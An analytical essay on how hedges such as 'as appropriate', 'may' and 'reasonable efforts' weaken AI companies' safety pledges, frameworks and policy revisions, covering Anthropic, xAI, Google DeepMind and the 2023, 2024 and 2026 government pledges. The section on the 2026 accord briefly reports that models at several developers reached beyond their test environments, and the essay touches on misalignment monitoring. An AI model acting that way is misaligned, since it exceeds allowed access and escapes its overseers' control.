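# Hedged commitments in AI safety: what "as possible", "as appropriate" and "reasonable efforts" bind a company to do

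## What is a hedged commitment, and what kinds of hedge are there?

A hedged commitment is a promise with a word or clause, called a hedge, that makes it weaker, conditional or dependent on someone's judgement. Familiar hedges include "as appropriate", "as far as practicable" and "reasonable efforts". Lawyers have long written such phrases into contracts, treaties and safety regulations. AI companies and lawmakers now use them to set out how developers should handle severe risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon.

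In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises regular public reports on the risks its models pose. Each report will document tests of the models' capabilities and behaviour, "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". Without the hedge "as appropriate", a report that covered only in-house tests would break the promise. The hedge means that such a report breaks it only if outside tests were appropriate, and Anthropic judges whether they were.

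Hedged wording appears in pledges to governments, company safety frameworks and laws. Pledges are voluntary statements that companies often sign at political events. Examples are the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The research organisation METR counted twelve such frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The laws include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lawmakers based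 all three partly on the company frameworks, so a company's wording can have effects well beyond that company.

### How the hedges work

The simplest hedge is a weak verb. Anthropic "will" disclose the existence of every redaction in a public risk report, but it will only "aim to" keep redactions to a minimum. An undisclosed redaction would therefore be a breach, but extensive redactions alone would not. "May" is weaker still. If Anthropic confirms an internal report of noncompliance that involves a material safety risk, it will notify its board and "may" notify the public, so it has not committed to telling the public.

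An effort standard is a promise to try to a stated degree, so the test is how hard the company tried. For example, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, but adds that it will not necessarily delay development in the meantime. A feasibility qualifier, such as "as far as practicable", limits the duty to what the company can do, so the test is whether anyone in its position could have done it, and at what cost. A superseded 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a similar qualifier in plain language. If the company was "unable to implement" required safeguards immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk until they were in place.

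Discretion clauses leave the decision to the party making the promise. "As appropriate" is the most common, and "if deemed necessary" has the same effect. The survey *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found discretionary language in most frameworks' commitments to pause. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and their executives typically had final authority. The survey notes that there may be good reasons for this discretion, since nobody yet knows which practices work.

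A promise with a firm verb can still be soft if its threshold is undefined. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it "will" reduce interim risk to "acceptable levels", but METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. "Severe" and "catastrophic" have the same problem. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions, such as the one in SB 53, in separate documents. Explicit numerical risk thresholds would help, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safety frameworks typically lack the kind found in aviation or nuclear power.

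An escape clause releases the company from a commitment under stated conditions, which often concern its competitors. For example, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. During the delay, it must build a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

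The right to amend is easy to overlook because it usually sits in a different part of the document from the promises it affects. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Five versions of the policy took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though readers easily got the impression that it was binding itself. A commenter replied that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. That seems too strong, since Anthropic must publish its changes and so at least has to weaken the policy publicly. But the commenter is right that even the most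 firmly worded commitment constrains the company no more than the procedure for removing it does.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, discretion and conditionality

Only some of this wording is vague in the strict sense of having unclear borders. "Significantly more capable" is one example. There are clear cases at either end, but the wording doesn't settle whether a new model in between is significantly more capable than its predecessor.

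A phrase is ambiguous when it has two readings, each of which may be precise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set one threshold at AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year. After readers raised the point, Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. A footnote in the current version illustrates the difference. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, effective scale grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Two such years packed into one would mean growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, so a company could cross the threshold on one reading and fall well short on the other. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the rate of progress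 in capabilities. Redrafting one sentence can remove an ambiguity like this, whereas redrafting a vague phrase usually only reduces the number of unclear cases.

A discretionary commitment may be perfectly clear, but it leaves the choice to a particular person. A conditional commitment applies only once a trigger occurs. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts how the writer Holden Karnofsky made this the general form of safety frameworks: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place. Such a promise can be very strict if outsiders can see whether the trigger has occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), instead makes the trigger a belief held by the people making the promise. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe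 differently, we would stop".

Real clauses mix these features. Anthropic says it will publish a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed. Anyone can observe whether a model has been publicly deployed, but "significantly" is vague, and "determines" leaves the decision to Anthropic. If Anthropic replaced "significantly" with a score on a named test, it would have less discretion, because it would only have to check the score.

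### Conduct and result, rule and standard

Lawyers also distinguish an obligation of result, which is a duty to bring about a certain outcome, from an obligation of conduct, which is a duty to act with a certain diligence whatever the outcome. A courier who undertakes to deliver a parcel by Friday has an obligation of result. A surgeon ordinarily has an obligation of conduct, so a patient's death does not by itself prove a breach, and careless surgery is a breach even if the patient recovers. Anthropic's promise of a risk report every three to six months is an obligation of result. Anthropic does not accept such an obligation on misuse. It expects to keep meeting its own criteria but offers no guarantee against attackers who continually adapt.

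A rule specifies in advance what counts as compliance, as a speed limit does. A standard requires a quality, such as reasonable care, and leaves someone to decide later whether the conduct had it. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced a rule with a standard for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. Its earlier policy had called for 1% of computing power to go to elicitation, which anyone with access to the computing logs could have checked. The new text required Anthropic to match the efforts it expected of potential adversaries, so checking compliance first requires a judgment about what adversaries would do.

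These two distinctions are independent. The 1% requirement was a rule about conduct, while a promise to keep risk at an acceptable level is a standard about a result. An obligation of conduct therefore need not be loose, and a company that promises a result may have promised very little if nobody can say what the result is.

### Five questions for reading a hedge

The same hedge, such as "reasonable efforts", can create a serious duty in one document and almost none in another, depending on the answers to five questions.

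1. Who decides whether the company kept the promise? If the company alone decides, the commitment is self-judging. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the voluntary commitments of leading AI developers in roughly these terms: the developers design the commitments, define the risks, select the evaluation criteria and revise the text unilaterally. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve it when the case for going ahead leans heavily on a comparison with the risks from other developers' models.

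2. Against what benchmark? An inward-facing standard measures effort against the company's own practice, and an outward-facing one measures it against what comparable companies do. The benchmark and the judge can come from different places. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside review becomes mandatory when a report on a highly capable model is "significantly redacted", which turns on what a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important. Yet it is the company's officers, board or trust who apply that test.

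3. On what record? Somebody has to be able to see what the company did. Anthropic gives the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted one. Across the industry, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists scarce public information among the reasons why outsiders have done little to assess compliance.

4. Who can challenge the decision? Anthropic's staff can report suspected noncompliance anonymously, and the trust can demand an external review. About once a year a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether the outcomes were good. The policy gives members of the public no comparable route.

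5. What follows from a breach? Sometimes only embarrassment. The White House accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding, Mascellino reported. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". A statute can attach a fine to the same form of words.

### One promise at five strengths

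Suppose a company wants to promise to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release. This table lists five hypothetical wordings of that promise, from strongest to weakest.

| Wording | Evidence that would prove a breach |
|---|---|
| "We will not release a model until an outside evaluator has completed the tests in Annex A and published the results." | A release date earlier than the publication date, or a listed test missing from the results. |
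| "We will test every model before release." | Company records, or testimony from staff, showing that a model went out untested. |
| "We will use reasonable efforts to test every model before release." | Proof that a model went out untested, and also that a reasonable developer with the same time, staff and money would have tested it. |
| "We will test models before release as appropriate." | Internal records showing that the company thought a test appropriate and skipped it, or never considered the question. If an outsider may review the judgement itself, proof that no sensible developer could have reached it. |
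| "We aim to test models before release." | Proof that the company had no such aim, for instance plans that never included any testing. A skipped test is not enough. |

Outsiders can prove a breach of the strongest wording in the table using public dates. Further down the table, the evidence they need is in company files, and then in what people inside the company intended. To prove a breach of the weakest wording, they would probably need a whistleblower or a court order.

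A commitment with a firm verb can still allow weak tests. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A developer that had promised only to "test every model" could run evaluations like those without breaking its promise. The strongest wording therefore names the tests, though its value still depends on what the annex specifies.

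The same review includes a real breach of a numerical rule. Anthropic had promised evaluations every three months and finished one round three days late. It judged the risk minimal, said the delay had produced better evaluations, and lengthened the interval to six months in the new policy, which also clarified how the interval is defined. This was a trivial safety failure, but the company could identify it only because the policy specified a number of months instead of promising to evaluate models "regularly".

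That change of interval also matters for proving a breach. If a company can rewrite its policy, anyone alleging a breach must show which version was in force on the day of the release. This is fairly easy for Anthropic's policy, because the company commits to publishing each version on or before its effective date and logging what changed.

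## What have AI companies promised governments, and with what qualifiers?

AI companies have made joint pledges that governments published, and no single company can rewrite these the way it can rewrite its own safety framework. The main ones are the voluntary commitments made at the White House in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

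### The White House commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September. Each commitment has a one-sentence heading and an explanatory paragraph, and the two often differ in strength.

Most of the soft verbs are in the headings. The companies would "work toward" sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, "invest in" cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and incentivise outsiders to find and report flaws. Taken alone, these verbs require little. For example, a company that sends someone to a few meetings about sharing information has worked toward sharing it, even if it never shares any.

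The paragraphs underneath require more. To work toward information sharing, a company had to set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. Within a week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded one, the Frontier Model Forum. Investing in cybersecurity included limiting access to model weights to staff who needed it for their jobs. To encourage reports of flaws, a company had to offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, and anyone can check whether a company has a bug bounty.

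The verb in a heading is a poor guide to how much a company has promised. In the heading on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose dangerous behaviour, the companies "commit to" internal and external red-teaming. The paragraph under it commits them only to developing a testing regime for major public releases and giving "significant attention" to a list of dangers that includes biological risks and self-replication. The companies named no particular test, and no result that would stop a release.

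Some of the commitments use a company's own practice as the benchmark. A company's programme for detecting insider threats had to be consistent with the protection it gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guarded its secrets carelessly could guard its weights carelessly too. Companies also promised reports on significant new public releases, but the reports had to cover tests for dangerous capabilities only to the extent that disclosure was responsible. That limit is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone develop one. But the company decides what is responsible, and readers can't see what it left out.

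The clause on scope probably matters more than any of the verbs. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the companies gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 among their examples of that frontier. The clause therefore excluded every model on sale at the time. Its effect on later models depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover practically every flagship model since. If it means the time of each release, they cover a new model only when it is more powerful than everything already released, and a company that always came second would never have a model in scope. The named examples favour July 2023, but the commitments include no measure of "overall more powerful", and a small model that was unusually good at chemistry might fall outside.

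The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force, but they did not specify whose regulations. By January 2026, both the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 imposed duties on developers of highly capable models, and a company could argue that these laws had ended its commitments. One reply could be that no federal law covers the same issues. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as still at an impasse in September 2026, with President Trump opposed to legislation. The reply seems stronger because the document came from the White House, but the wording does not settle which regulations count.

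### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments with sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu and France's Mistral. The UK government published them on May 21, 2024, and last added signatories on February 7, 2025. The companies reaffirmed the eight promises of 2023 in much the same words, then added a new set about severe risks. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. That promise has a firm verb and a date, and it requires a public document, so a missed deadline would be easy to prove.

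The new set also includes the strongest sentence in any of the three pledges, with no "aim to" or "as appropriate" to soften it. The companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

How much this promise binds a company depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself. A threshold marks the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice any meaningful help with a biological weapon, and another sets it at a model that can guide a novice through the whole process. A model that gives partial help could oblige the first company to stop while the second carried on, and both would be keeping the promise. Companies should take input on thresholds from trusted actors, including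 their home governments "as appropriate", but no government has to approve the result.

The company also judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it may continue if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below it. The ban applies only if mitigations "cannot" keep the risk below the threshold, so a company that expects to find an adequate safeguard later can argue that it may keep developing the model in the meantime.

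A hedge elsewhere in the commitments weakens the promise not to develop dangerous models. Companies promise to assess risks before deployment, with no qualifier, but before and during training only "as appropriate". A company that considers tests during training inappropriate may learn that a model is dangerous only once it exists, which is too late to stop its development. By then, thieves could already steal the weights and the company's own staff may be using the model.

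Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons. A company could therefore raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross, but it would have to do so in public, because thresholds should come with an explanation and specific examples of intolerable risk.

Companies promise to be publicly open about how they carry out the commitments "except insofar as" this would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. A company therefore can't withhold something merely because it is commercially sensitive, but has to weigh the harm of disclosure against the public benefit. It's less clear whether the same weighing applies to risk, since the exception could cover any increase in risk or only a disproportionate one. Either way, the company decides, and an outsider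 would need to know roughly what it had withheld to dispute the decision. Companies should still give trusted actors, including home governments, more detailed information, though again "as appropriate".

The last commitment is to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing a company's risks and its adherence to its framework. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The commitment is still useful because such a company must publicly admit what outsiders might otherwise only suspect.

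### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump published the accord on September 29, 2026. The six companies that signed it were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both earlier pledges, did not sign. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explained that "super intelligence" in the accord's title refers broadly to AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, issued the same day, that replaced the older term. The accord also has a plainer title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

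Its core is four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) set out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
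2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

According to Mascellino, companies "should" establish the four layers, while webindia123 paraphrased the same duties with "must". On its own, "should" recommends an action without promising it. But in their closing sentence, which webindia123 quoted directly, the signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires these controls and audits. If the signatories used "should" for the layers, the fairest reading is that the companies firmly promised to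 do something they described loosely.

The looseness comes mainly from the phrase "operating as intended", because the company being audited decides what its controls are intended to do. If a company designs its monitoring to catch only the crudest attempts to get help with a weapon, and the monitoring reliably catches those, the auditor can report that it operates as intended. The four layers don't clearly require the auditor to assess whether the design was good enough.

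The clause on hacking can be read as stricter. If it is an obligation of result, every unauthorised intrusion by a model would be a breach, however careful the company had been. That would be demanding, given that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. On a weaker reading, the clause requires only robust controls intended to prevent intrusions, and a company that has them keeps its promise even if a control fails.

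Duball noted that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". In practice, a signatory that breaks its word would face criticism from the public, its customers and the president, but no penalty under the accord. Trump did name agencies that could deal with misuse of the models, including the Department of Justice and the FBI, but Duball pointed out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump also promised an overseer and a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Days later, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton,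 the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members.

Critics objected to the vague, broad language. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) added in *Read the deal* that the companies were already taking some of the promised measures, or had promised them before. That complaint is fair for the internal controls but less so for the auditor and the board committee, because the Seoul signatories had agreed only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and neither earlier pledge required a board committee. Rugaber and colleagues also reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described this part in firmer terms than the accord did, saying the companies' boards would "independently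 review" the auditors' reports.

Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the accord a start, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and best practices as models improve. Auditors could measure each company against shared standards as well as its own intentions. How much that would add depends on how demanding the standards are, and under the accord the companies would write the standards themselves.

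### The five questions applied to the three pledges

| Question | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the company kept the promise? | The company. | The company, using thresholds it set. | The company, with findings from an outside auditor. |
| Against what benchmark? | Mostly the company's own practice. | The company's own thresholds, with account taken of best practice and international standards. | Whether controls operate as the company intended. |
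| On what record? | Public reports on significant new releases. | A public framework and public updates, subject to the exception for risk and commercial secrets. | Reports to a board committee, with no stated duty to publish them. |
| Who can challenge the decision? | No outsider has a formal route. | No outsider has a formal route, though governments may receive more detail. | The auditor and the board committee, but no member of the public. |
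| What follows from a breach? | No stated penalty. | No stated penalty. | No stated penalty. |

The 2026 accord provides the most internal scrutiny but gives outsiders the least information. An auditor who found serious failings would report them to a board committee, and the public might never hear of them.

### Which duties the companies hedged

Companies rarely hedged promises to set something up. The commitments to join a forum, run a bug bounty, publish a framework and appoint an auditor are all worded fairly plainly. These steps cost little compared with training a large model, and a company can be sure of completing them. The qualifiers mostly apply to testing during training, sharing details with governments and using outside evaluations, which could slow development, expose information or give outsiders a say.

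Scientific uncertainty may explain some of these qualifiers, but not all of them. The 2023 signatories acknowledged that safety evaluation was still an open area of research, and a company can sensibly promise to run tests without promising particular results. Sending a government more detailed information is not a scientific problem, yet the Seoul signatories qualified that duty too. The reason for qualifying testing during training is less clear. Results from a half-trained model may be a poor guide to the finished one, but testing could also interrupt an expensive training run. The wording is consistent with both motives, and I would not infer bad faith from it.

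The promise to stop is the exception, because it could cost a company more than any other promise and yet has the firmest verb. The companies kept their freedom in that case by setting the thresholds themselves. The 2026 accord has fewer visible qualifiers than the Seoul commitments, and it applies monitoring to training without an "as appropriate". But the companies had no need to qualify a promise to stop or a duty to publish, because the accord's four layers contain neither.

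## How do company safety frameworks hedge, and how has their wording changed?

The Seoul signatories promised to stop at thresholds that each company would set in its own safety framework, so the frameworks determine how much that promise requires. The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI published in December 2025 and later revised. It covers the twelve companies that had published a framework. Six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published none.

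### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% for a practice it doesn't mention, 50% for moderately detailed coverage and 100% for exemplary coverage. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards and security, and governance. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

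The marks are low partly because SaferAI chose an aspirational standard. It therefore also calculated the score for a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion. That company would get 47%, 39%, 54% and 75% under the four headings, an average of 54%, or three times the median. At least one company has already written each of those provisions, so the others can't easily argue that it is impossible. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20%. Companies can copy risk committees and internal audits from banks without waiting for new science. However, the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a lot without constraining itself much.

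SaferAI marks down what it calls discretionary language, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will", because it thinks a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a risk appears. On some criteria, a company can make up for weak wording by letting third parties verify its practices. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, partly because Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also looks beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

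The disagreement reflects the study's main limit, that it scores documents and not conduct. A careful company scores badly if its framework is sparse, and well-written promises earn credit even when the company breaks them. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The study also scores whether a practice is present, not how good it is, so a clearly defined threshold earns credit even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI published its reasoning for every score and disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. A gap of a few points means little, and the scores are more useful for finding hedges than for ranking companies.

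### Where companies keep their discretion

No company scored above 50% for promising to halt development when its safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", so xAI decides both whether the risks qualify and whether to act. OpenAI makes a firmer commitment in its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to "halt further development" at its critical capability level, but its leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

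Commitments to outside review are similarly hedged. Only OpenAI and G42 described any external check on their safeguards against misuse, and both kept it optional. G42 would seek expert advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate". OpenAI would have third parties evaluate its safeguards if it deemed this necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available". None of the twelve promised to let external evaluators write their reports without interference.

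Seven companies scored 25% or less on sharing information with governments and other developers. Low scorers typically wrote that they "may" or "aim to" share something. G42 and Anthropic each scored 90% because they specified what they would share and with whom.

Companies were much more specific about internal procedure. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Amazon spent nearly three pages on security and named its encryption standards. Companies can cite established standards for cybersecurity but few for safeguards against AI misuse. Immature science therefore explains part of the pattern, but not the optional wording on information sharing.

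### xAI: from "would" to "may"

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both made some firm commitments optional. In February 2025, xAI released a draft framework that it planned to update within three months (xAI, 2025). The final version is dated August 20, six months after the draft (xAI, 2025).

| Subject | Draft, February 2025 | Final version, August 2025 |
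|---|---|---|
| Usual verb | "would" | "may" |
| Outside testing | External red teams would test the safeguards. | xAI "may" give external red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. |
| Law enforcement | xAI would notify it "immediately". | "we may notify" |
| Capability thresholds | Specific thresholds. | xAI removed them. |

Under the draft's wording, even a delay in notifying law enforcement would have broken the commitment. Because the verb changed, xAI could decide not to notify anyone and still comply with the August version.

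The comparison makes the draft look stronger than it was, though. xAI expected the draft to apply only to future models that were not yet in development, so its fairly firm promises did not cover the models the company was already building or selling. The August framework's promises are weak, but they cover existing models such as Grok.

xAI's removal of the thresholds is harder to defend. SaferAI points out that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and that xAI had removed them by August. If xAI was already developing Grok 4 in February, the draft never applied to it, and the timing doesn't prove why the thresholds were removed. But xAI gave no clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether it found the thresholds badly designed or inconvenient. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published extensive reasons for dropping its promise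 to pause unilaterally.

xAI's August framework set a misuse threshold of more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It also set a numerical criterion for misalignment, using MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. In the discussion of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique that appeared about two weeks later, one writer objected that a model's tendency to lie under pressure is almost unrelated to the risk of misalignment. If so, xAI could meet its criterion and learn very little about that risk.

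### Google DeepMind: from "will" to "may"

Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025 and version 3.0, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), in September. Both versions rely on safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that the company has reduced a model's severe risks far enough.

| Subject | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
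|---|---|---|
| Safety case after release | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Internal oversight | Bodies "such as" three named councils. | "appropriate governance function" |
| Halting | The response "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. | No equivalent sentence. |
| Threshold for faster AI research | Progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024. | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". |
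| Releases that need an approved safety case | General availability. | All external deployments, and some large internal ones. |
| Revising the framework | "as appropriate" | At least once a year. |

The first row shows the clearest loosening. Version 2.0 set no deadline for updating a safety case, but Google DeepMind would have broken its commitment if it had never updated one. Under version 3.0, it could never update one and still keep its commitment, because an update is only a possibility and depends on being "deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Google DeepMind didn't specify who reads the monitoring results and decides.

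When Google DeepMind changed its framework's wording on councils, the main loss was a firm statement that the AGI Safety Council would periodically review how the company implemented the framework. A journalist or regulator could have asked that council whether it had done the review. Under version 3.0, they would first have to find out which part of Google was the appropriate governance function. The rest of the change was small, because the earlier text had introduced the councils with "such as", described their job as approving response plans, and sent safety cases to an unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body".

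Under version 2.0, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress clearly crossed the AI research threshold. Version 3.0 gives neither a multiple nor a period for comparison, so the company has more room to argue that a given acceleration isn't substantial.

The last two rows of the table show changes that made the framework stricter. Version 2.0 required approval of the safety case only before general availability, so Google DeepMind could have given a dangerous model to selected customers first. Version 3.0 required approval before those limited releases too, although it loosened the requirements for safety cases after release.

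### Clauses that measure risk against competitors

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta all let competitors' behaviour affect what they have to do, but the comparison enters at different points.

Meta's framework builds a comparison with other models into its threshold, which applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a competitor's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it. Meta's promise to stop development when mitigations fail, one of the firmest that SaferAI found, would then not apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead has a clause on marginal risk, the extra risk that one company's model adds to what already exists. The clause lets OpenAI judge whether its safeguards are adequate by comparing them with its competitors' practices.

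Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds compare a model with a world without generative AI, so competitors' models don't affect them. The company does consider those models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". It may also accept its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds that of "other models with similar capabilities". The clause doesn't specify which other models, so the company could choose the least secure one for comparison.

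SaferAI reported that version 2.0 had no such provision. That is correct for deployment, but version 2.0 already included a comparison with other models for security. Google DeepMind could recommend less security if, for example, its model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 changed the example to public models "that have weaker security applied", so competitors' weak security, rather than their models' safety record, became a reason to recommend less.

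Such clauses could lower a shared baseline. As a simplified example, suppose three careful companies sell equally capable models, and each blocks 99% of dangerous requests. People make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon, and the same requests get past every company's filters.

1. At first, 10 attempts succeed.
2. A fourth company releases an equally capable model that blocks only 90%. Attackers switch to it, and 100 attempts succeed.
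3. One careful company notices that anyone it refuses can use the fourth company's model. It relaxes its own filters to 90%. The total stays at 100, so its marginal risk is zero.
4. The other two careful companies make the same comparison, now against two weaker models, and relax as well. The total is still 100.
5. The fourth company improves its filters to 99%. The total remains 100, because the other three now block only 90%. If they had kept their original filters, it would have fallen back to 10.

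No company broke its framework, and each of the three can now cite the other two as a reason not to tighten. If another developer released a model that blocked only 80%, the process could repeat from a lower level.

The zero in step 3 also depends on every filter missing the same requests. Suppose the filters fail independently and attackers try all four models. After the fourth company arrives, 1,000 × (1 − 0.99³ × 0.9), or about 127, attempts succeed. Once all four block only 90%, about 344 succeed, or 1,000 × (1 − 0.9⁴). In that case, every company that relaxes its filter adds risk.

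The clauses allow a company to weaken its safeguards when competitors' safeguards are weaker, but don't require it to. Google DeepMind lists competitors' safeguards as one consideration among several, and its governance function can still refuse a release.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, points out that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The example partly supports this, since a company that stays at 99% after step 2 bears the cost of stricter filters, loses some legitimate customers, and prevents no attacks until the fourth company improves. Google DeepMind similarly argues that its recommended security levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

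This is a serious problem, but a company could deal with it by writing an explicit exception to a fixed threshold. The company would announce that it was lowering a safeguard because of a particular competitor, and outsiders could then ask it to restore the safeguard once the competitor improved. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly did this by requiring the company to acknowledge the overall level of risk if it used its competitor clause. Meta's wording works less well because if a model doesn't reach the threshold, Meta has no exception to announce.

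### The versions in force in late 2026

Since SaferAI's comparison, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have tightened some of their wording, mainly on when they must act and how they record changes. They have kept most of their discretion over outside review and what risk is acceptable.

The latest framework listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page is version 3.1, published on April 17, 2026. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, identifies two main changes: the company added lower thresholds that trigger an assessment before a risk becomes severe, and it raised its recommended security for models that people could seriously misuse. Under version 3.0, the company would accept a model's risk "if, for example," it met certain conditions, which left room for other grounds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) omits "for example", a less visible change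 that may matter as much. The company also now promises periodic assessments of misalignment risk once a model reaches the relevant threshold, whereas version 3.0 called its approach to misalignment "illustrative only".

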